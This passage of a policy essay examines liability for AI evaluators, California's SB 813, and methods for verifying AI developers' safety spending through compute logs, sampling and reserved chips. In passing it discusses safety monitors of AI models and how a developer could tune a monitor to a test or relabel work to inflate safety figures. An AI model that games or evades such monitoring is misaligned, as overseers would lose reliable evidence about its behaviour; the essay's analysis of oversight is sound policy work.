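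PIP was bankrupt and TÜV was solvent, but an AI developer may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars while its evaluator may be a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, so suing the evaluator would rarely do much to compensate victims. The better reason to make evaluators liable is that liability might make them more careful.

### When does liability pay for a better test?

Suppose an evaluator's usual testing finds a serious flaw 60% of the time when there is one. Spending another $200,000 would raise this to 80%. About 5% of models have such a flaw, so the extra testing prevents a miss in

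0.05 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.01

or one evaluation in 100. If the evaluator owed *D* dollars for every miss, the extra testing would save it 0.01 × *D* on average. Liability alone therefore pays for the testing only if *D* is more than $20 million. If only a quarter of misses led to a successful claim, each claim would have to cost the evaluator more than $80 million.

Suppose the contract caps the evaluator's liability at $1 million and only the developer can sue. The extra testing costs the evaluator $200,000 and saves it an average of $10,000 in liability, so the evaluator is $190,000 better off skipping it. Removing the cap may not help much. If a missed flaw causes $500 million of harm, the extra testing prevents an average of $5 million of harm per evaluation, 25 times its cost. But an evaluator with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the testing saves it an average of only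 $50,000.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the evaluator pays for every miss, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts decide that reasonable care includes the extra testing, an evaluator that does it owes nothing, even for the flaws it misses. An evaluator that skips it may have to pay in the 2% of evaluations where the usual testing misses a flaw, so the threshold falls to $10 million. But if most evaluators skip the extra testing and courts accept that as normal practice, negligence law gives them no reason to add it.

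Victims would also struggle to prove that the lack of extra testing mattered. The extra testing would find 20 of every 40 flaws that the usual testing misses. Civil courts generally require proof that it would more likely than not have made the difference, and an even chance is just short of that standard.

### Insurance, fines and the risk of driving evaluators away

The table compares five approaches for the same evaluator, which has $5 million in assets, and the same $500 million of harm.

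| Approach | Average saving from the extra $200,000 of testing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts expect the extra testing | Up to $100,000 | Victims must prove carelessness and its effect |
| Strict liability | $50,000 | Careful evaluators pay for bad luck |
| Strict liability with a $1 million cap | $10,000 | Victims bear nearly all the harm |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance of $50 million | $500,000, at first to the insurer | The insurer has to check the evaluator's work |
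| Inspection of one file in five, with a $2 million fine for skipping the test | $400,000 | Someone has to decide which tests to require |

Fines work well when an evaluator skips a test, because an inspector can impose one whether or not the evaluator missed a flaw. Liability matters only in the few cases where the omission leads to harm and somebody sues. Professional discipline can work like fines, and an evaluator with little money may still fear losing its accreditation. However, neither fines nor discipline compensates a patient who is harmed.

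An insurer would gain $500,000 from the extra testing, so it could offer the evaluator a discount of more than $200,000 for doing it. But the evaluator would still miss a flaw in 1% of its evaluations after the extra testing. Under strict liability, the insurer would expect to pay $500,000 in claims per evaluation and would have to charge at least that much, which few nonprofits could afford. Under negligence, a careful evaluator would owe nothing for those misses, so its insurance should be much cheaper.

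Liability could realistically drive evaluators away. In July 2010, a new American law exposed credit rating agencies to greater liability for ratings quoted in bond prospectuses. The three biggest agencies refused to let companies quote their ratings, part of the bond market stalled, and the regulator almost immediately waived its requirement to include them. AI evaluators could also refuse, and nonprofits would probably leave first because they have little money to set aside for claims.

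Evaluators that stayed in the field despite the risk of liability might write evasively. An evaluator that now writes "we expect skilled attackers to get past these safeguards within a month" might instead report that it "identified no conclusive evidence of failure within the agreed scope". Legislators could reduce this danger by protecting honest forecasts and statements of doubt, while keeping evaluators liable for misreporting what they did or ignoring an obvious warning.

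Developers' own insurance is also uncertain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen so far, but warns that this could change quickly if insurers add exclusions. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide promptly on insurers' requests to exclude AI, and to require the developers they buy from to carry explicit cover.

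Private insurers cannot cover the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that the market could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that almost nobody could insure against the collapse of critical infrastructure. It also expects insurers to have trouble pricing criminal misuse, as in the hospital case. In the nuclear industry, a cap on liability combined with compulsory insurance partly solves the problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that this pays victims quickly but leaves a gap between what they receive and what an accident could cost. Governments would have to fill that gap, so they have a financial reason to care about the quality of evaluations.

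### What the developer still owes

The patient usually does better to sue the developer, which built the model and can afford to pay. The patient would probably have to show negligence, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why that may be hard. AI agents can cause harm in ways that are difficult to foresee, and a developer might blame the criminals who broke its safeguards. As the paper argues, developers that claim to foresee their models' benefits but not their harms deserve suspicion.

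An evaluation can help an injured patient show that a developer was negligent. Some American judges use the Hand formula, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose a $1 million filter would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the developer should have installed the filter. Outsiders can rarely estimate that 1%, but *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that internal risk assessments can supply such figures. It also argues that a failure to test rigorously against attacks would be strong evidence of negligence. *Liability Rules and Standards*, by the US government agency NTIA, similarly expects internal records to help injured people understand what caused the harm.

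Developers have a reason not to commission a tough evaluation, because its findings could be used against them in court. If an evaluator warned of a flaw in January and the developer released the model in February, a lawyer for a patient harmed by that flaw would show the jury the warning. Mandatory evaluations would help, because developers couldn't avoid the evidence by not asking for it.

Common practice also affects what counts as negligence. Under the English *Bolam* rule, professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. If AI developers routinely settled for two-week evaluations, that could become accepted practice. American courts can be stricter with industries that lag behind. In 1932, one court held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their boats with radios, although few tugboats had them.

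### Protecting evaluators that test in good faith

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Evaluators want one because someone who tests a model, for example by trying to make a chatbot produce instructions for a cyberattack, may break the company's terms of use, lose their account or face a claim under computer-crime laws. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop supported legal and technical protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Existing protections mostly cover people looking for security holes. According to Princeton CITP, Harley Geiger, who spoke at the workshop, wanted the law to also cover tests for problems such as discrimination and harmful answers.

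Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors that follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a liability gap. The protection should therefore cover the act of testing but not a careless report. An evaluator that attacked the hospital model responsibly shouldn't have to defend against a lawsuit from the model's developer. If the evaluator then claimed to have run 200 attacks when it had run 20, the safe harbour shouldn't protect it from a lawsuit by the patient.

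### Should a passed evaluation protect the developer?

Developers would like a safe harbour of their own, and California nearly gave them one. SB 813, the law that lets the state designate expert AI auditors, began in 2025 as a bill that would have made developers certified by private panels eligible for "certain legal protections", according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney.

Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, certification at the time of an injury was a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system and uses it anyway. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

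Supporters wanted to reward developers for accepting outside scrutiny that the state wasn't going to require. A group of academics and other experts argued that independent bodies could update standards faster than a government agency, and that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt AI. The idea has some merit, since a developer that pays for a demanding evaluation and fixes the problems it reveals deserves some credit in court.

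The committee's staff replied that certified developers would have little reason to look for new dangers, and that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, also hoped to become a certifier. Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, pointed out that a developer can already tell a court that it followed good standards. This point seems decisive, because the existing defense credits careful developers without protecting those that found a lenient certifier.

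McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The patient could then have won with evidence to the contrary, but the company would have held most of it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that the presumption was still in the bill that May, but it was gone by the following January. In July 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) recorded a new clause, which became law in September with slightly different wording.

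In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit performed to a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to the final text on GovBuddy. The law also creates no liability merely for failing to meet such a standard. The hospital model's developer could therefore show a California jury that it had hired a designated auditor. The patient's lawyer could ask how thorough the auditor had been and what the developer did with the findings.

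## How can spending on AI safety be verified?

A developer accused of negligence might tell the jury how much it spends on safety. Companies already pay accountants to check their spending, so this claim should be easier to verify than a claim that a model is safe. But the best-known promise about safety spending, made by OpenAI, was so vague that people still disagree about what it meant.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), also introduced a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who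 said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to a summary by daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in the first year and doubled that number every year. The team would get about 5% of the company's compute over the four years if it had 20,000 chips throughout, and about 1% if it had 5,000. Either allocation would arguably keep the promise, because the 20% applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

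It was also unclear who should get the compute. The announcement called the team OpenAI's chief bet but expected many other teams to contribute. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. His description is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which was about superintelligence and presented the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Under his description, work that OpenAI was already doing could count towards the 20%.

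In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on big technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This is a share of money rather than compute, so it includes salaries.

### What developers disclose now

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It published the figure as one of several measures of how fast AI is developing, and called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding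 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators working at the company will monitor such figures.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number much lower than those in other people's proposals. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly show the company's total effort.

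Suppose a developer spends $700 million on research compute and $300 million on research staff, and safety work accounts for 6% of the compute spending and 20% of the staff spending. The safety budget is then $42 million plus $60 million, or about 10% of the total. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion, but it couldn't separate out staff costs.

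Safety work's share of compute in a single week also depends on how much other research is running. If safety work uses a steady 6 units of compute a week, its share is 6% in a week when all research uses 100 units, but 10% in a quiet week when no large model is in training and research uses only 60. A developer that chose the week afterwards could report the higher figure.

In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20% figure, which readers could easily confuse with the 2023 pledge. The company had expanded the monitoring of its newest models, and said the monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running trained models) being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring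 would add 2% to the total.

### One set of books, eight answers

A hypothetical developer uses 100 units of compute for research and another 100 to serve its customers. Of the research compute, 4 units go to alignment (getting models to do what people intend), 3 to testing whether models have dangerous abilities, 5 to safeguards on models already in use, and 8 to training that makes models both better behaved and more useful.

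| What counts as safety work | Units | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 4 | 4% | 2% |
| The above, plus tests for dangerous abilities | 7 | 7% | 3.5% |
| The above, plus safeguards on models in use | 12 | 12% | 6% |
| The above, plus training with both benefits | 20 | 20% | 10% |

The developer could report any figure from 2% to 20% without falsifying any records. It could also raise its reported figure from 7% one year to 20% the next without changing how it uses its chips.

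The last 8 units are the hardest to classify. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among current techniques for aligning AI. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. It also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted to use, so a developer would have paid for most of this training even if it cared nothing about safety.

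The *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to measuring research and development, counts work on a prototype as research as long as the main aim is further technical improvement. The work stops counting once the design is largely settled and the main aim is to prepare for production or sale. A developer could apply the same test to safety by asking what each project is mainly for. But a company can describe its aims however it likes, and the people who run a project may sincerely disagree about them.

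Two proposals from November 2026 use a stricter rule. Both aim to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable, which requires separating that compute from the rest. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to measure perfectly. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities work than let companies disguise capabilities work as something else.

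That preference also makes sense for checking safety spending, since a developer gains from exaggerating it. The strict rule excludes the 8 units and might exclude some of the alignment research. But it would give a developer that wanted a high score a reason to move researchers away from work that also improves the product, even if that work did the most for safety.

A developer could instead count only the extra cost of safety. If the training cost 8 units and would have cost 6.5 without its safety component, the difference of 1.5 units is safety spending. This is the fairest method in principle, and it works well for OpenAI's monitoring, which the company could switch off. For most training, though, nobody runs the cheaper version, so the 6.5 figure is a guess.

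It would be simpler to report all four categories separately, as companies report their direct greenhouse gas emissions separately from those of their suppliers and customers. Readers who think the 8 units are product development could then leave them out.

A developer's total compute also needs to be defined. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own cloud services and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the compute used for this counts as the developer's. A developer that left it out of the total would report a higher share of compute spent on safety.

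### How an outsider could check the figure

Before the reporting period starts, the developer should publish its definitions, examples of borderline projects, and the total it will use to calculate the share spent on safety. An outside checker can then test the reported share against rules that the developer can't adjust after seeing the result.

The developer should also label each project when it first gets compute. If anyone changes a label later, the system should record who did it and why. American tax law shows the value of early records. To claim the federal research credit for a new product, a company generally has to show that at least 80% of the research activities were part of a process of experimentation. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a federal appeals court refused a claim for the design of new vessels. The work may well have involved a lot of experimentation,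 but the company hadn't kept records at the time that could document how much of its employees' work met the test.

Companies also label spending too broadly when the label is worth money. Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud made up about 17% of the cost of its research tax reliefs in 2020–21. Labelling spending as safety earns a developer praise rather than a tax refund, so the temptation to mislabel is probably smaller, but it would grow if a law set a minimum share of spending for safety.

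#### Matching the records

Next, the checker compares the developer's records with its bills. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, along with the hours used, the chip type and the person or account responsible. Companies would also keep a record of the code and data for research jobs. Because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, the company would have to convert the hours into a common unit and publish the conversion rates.

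Suppose suppliers billed the developer for 10 million chip-hours in a quarter. The log accounts for 9.2 million of them, including 550,000 hours of safety work. The developer estimates that chips were idle for another 500,000 hours, and nobody can explain the remaining 300,000. Safety work is then 6% of the logged hours but 5.5% of the billed hours.

The unexplained hours matter even more if the aim is to slow AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors must check both that visible compute is used as claimed and that there is no hidden compute elsewhere. Hidden compute only makes the total too small when calculating a safety share, but it could defeat the purpose of a limit on capabilities research.

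The checker could compare the log with the total in a company's audited accounts. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts every year. The accounts won't show which jobs were safety work, but they make it harder to leave a whole data centre out of the total.

Payroll needs to be verified in the same way, because people do much of the safety work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which researchers' labour contributes slightly more than compute to progress in AI software, so a figure for compute alone leaves out a lot. METR has used Anthropic's internal data on compute and headcount, which suggests that a developer can share such records with an outsider.

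The OECD's *Frascati Manual* counts someone who spends 30% of their time on research as 0.3 of a full-time researcher. Under the American research tax credit, a company can count all of an employee's wages if at least 80% of their work qualifies. Ten engineers who each spend 80% of their time on safety would therefore count as ten people under the tax rule and eight under the OECD's. The OECD's method is better for measuring safety spending because the tax rule gives managers a reason to move everyone just over the 80% threshold. Definitions of safety spending should also cover pay in shares, which can be worth more than an AI researcher's salary.

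An accountant could do most of this matching as an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The accountant could report, for example, "We compared the log with the invoices and found a difference of 300,000 hours", which would be useful and requires no opinion about AI. However, the international standard for these engagements doesn't itself require the accountant to be independent of the client, so an assurance scheme would have to add that rule.

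#### Reclassifying a sample

An accountant can confirm that a project used 40,000 chip-hours, but probably can't tell whether the project was safety research. To check that, someone who understands AI research has to read a sample of project files and classify them without seeing the developer's labels.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer has classified as something other than capabilities work. Each project's chance of being chosen is proportional to the compute it uses. The share of sampled projects whose classification an outsider rejects is therefore an estimate of the share of compute that is misclassified.

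Suppose the developer says that safety work takes 20% of its research compute, and the outsider rejects 6 of 30 sampled safety projects. About a fifth of the safety compute is then mislabelled, and the true share is about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 19%. If the outsider rejects none of the 30, up to about 10% of the safety compute could still be mislabelled. It would be worth having a second expert classify the same sample. If the two often disagree, the definitions are at fault, and the developer may have labelled its projects in good faith.

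Dean and Larsen think better auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, audits would be accurate enough to check a limit on capabilities research, which takes up well over half of a company's compute in their illustration. They would be far too inaccurate to check Anthropic's safety share, because the error could be about as large as the share itself.

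#### Signing the report

At the end, a senior executive signs the figures and the outside checker signs a report on them. The report should state the share under each definition, and list the labels that changed during the period and the differences that nobody could explain.

ISSA 5000, the new international standard for assurance of sustainability reports, would be a good model for the checker's report. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It was written for figures that companies often calculate by their own methods, and it requires the practitioner to assess whether the company's criteria are suitable before accepting the work. A checker could begin with limited assurance and move to reasonable assurance once the developer's logs had proved reliable for a year or two. A developer that wanted to count the 8 units as pure safety research would then have to persuade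 the checker that this wouldn't mislead a reader.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute allocation every two weeks, through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California law requires and later moving to financial disclosures. Using financial disclosures is a good idea because executives who mislead investors can face lawsuits and fines. Frequent reports would help enforce a slowdown, but rivals could also use them to see when a company had started a big training run. Quarterly figures would be enough for a safety pledge.

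### Setting compute aside in advance

A report after the fact wouldn't have helped the Superalignment team, which needed chips during the year. Green bonds are one model for how a developer could protect a safety budget. A company that sells a green bond promises to spend the money on environmental projects. Under the industry's voluntary principles, the company tracks the money separately, for example in a sub-account, and reports each year on how it has used the money until all of it is spent. The European Union has a stricter standard, which requires an outside reviewer registered with the EU's markets regulator. It still lets a company put up to 15% of the money into projects for which the EU's detailed criteria aren't yet usable.

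A developer could similarly reserve a number of chips for safety research and set its scheduling software to block other jobs from running on them. The safety team would no longer need an executive's approval for each request, and a checker could confirm the reservation from the software's settings. If OpenAI had set aside a fixed number of chips in July 2023, it would have avoided the later dispute over what its 20% pledge meant.

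Reserved chips can sit idle if the team has too few researchers to use them, so the developer should report the hours used as well as the hours reserved. A reservation also doesn't prove that the developer is doing more safety work. The developer can move existing safety projects onto the reserved chips and give their old chips to the product team, just as a company can use a green bond to pay for a wind farm it was going to build anyway. The checker would need to compare the total amount of safety work before and after the reservation, using the same definitions.

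### Does spending measure the right thing?

Critics can object that a company's safety spending shows how hard it is trying but is weak evidence of whether its models are safe. Suppose OpenAI cut the compute needed for monitoring from 20% to 5% of the compute being monitored, and still caught the same dangerous behaviour. Its models would be just as safe, but its safety spending would fall. A developer required to spend a minimum share on safety might keep the less efficient monitoring, or run pointless experiments at the end of each quarter.

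A minimum share would also encourage relabelling other work as safety research. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification can happen without anyone deliberately lying. A manager who needs another 2% of safety compute to meet the minimum may come to see a project on making models follow instructions more reliably as safety research. Checks on a sample would catch some of this, but they work best when definitions are clear, and the definition of safety research is not.

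It is also unclear what the minimum should be. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a blog post, proposes that developers commit to using a quarter of their compute for safety before their models reach 205 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. The post describes its reasoning as simplified. A more basic problem with the comparison is that nuclear regulators require companies to build plants that can withstand particular accidents, not to spend a fixed share of their money on safety. The cost depends on what it takes to meet that requirement. The nuclear example therefore supports safety requirements better than it supports spending targets.

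*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses an economic model to relate the compute that developers move into safety research to the risk of catastrophe. Any model of this kind must assume how much each extra unit of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

Measures of results have problems of their own, however.

| Measure | What an outsider can check | How a developer could improve it without making AI safer |
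|---|---|---|
| Safety share of compute or staff | Logs, bills and payroll | Relabel product work |
| Dated safety goals | Whether the developer met them on time | Set easy goals |
| Experts' grades | The published evidence behind each grade | Write better policies and ignore them |
| Dangerous actions caught in a test | The result, by repeating the test | Tune the monitor to that test |
| Serious incidents | Reports and logs | Look for fewer incidents |

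Anthropic publishes dated safety goals and keeps a log of changes to them. In May 2026 it moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it had decided to use the resources for another safety goal. Readers learn more from this than they would from a spending figure, because they can see what was delayed and judge the explanation. But Anthropic sets both the goals and the dates, so it could avoid embarrassing delays by promising less.

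The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has experts grade companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades make companies easy to compare and cover things that spending figures don't measure, such as governance. They also partly reward openness, so a company that does good work in secret will score badly. That may be fair, since outsiders can't rely on work they can't see, but it means a poor grade doesn't prove that a company's models are dangerous.

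Tests of results are the best measures where they exist. If a developer's monitoring catches 48 of the 50 dangerous actions that an evaluator has planted, the cost of the monitoring hardly matters. But research that may take years to produce results has no comparable test. The Superalignment team was trying to solve a problem that its leaders described as unsolved, for systems that didn't yet exist. In its first year, an outsider could have confidently measured only whether the team had the chips and people it had been promised.

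Defenders of spending figures can argue that inputs are at least countable. Chip-hours can be counted from a log, while experts may disagree for years about whether a model is aligned. This is a good reason to publish spending on long-term research and to hold developers to specific promises about it. It is a much weaker reason to set a legal minimum for total safety spending, because most of that money goes on safeguards and tests whose results an evaluator can check directly.

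Spending figures are also useful as a warning. If the share of a developer's spending that goes to safety fell from 12% to 5% in one quarter under the same definitions, its board and evaluators should ask why. If the developer answered that it had found a cheaper way to monitor its models, an evaluator could test whether the new monitoring catches as much as the old.
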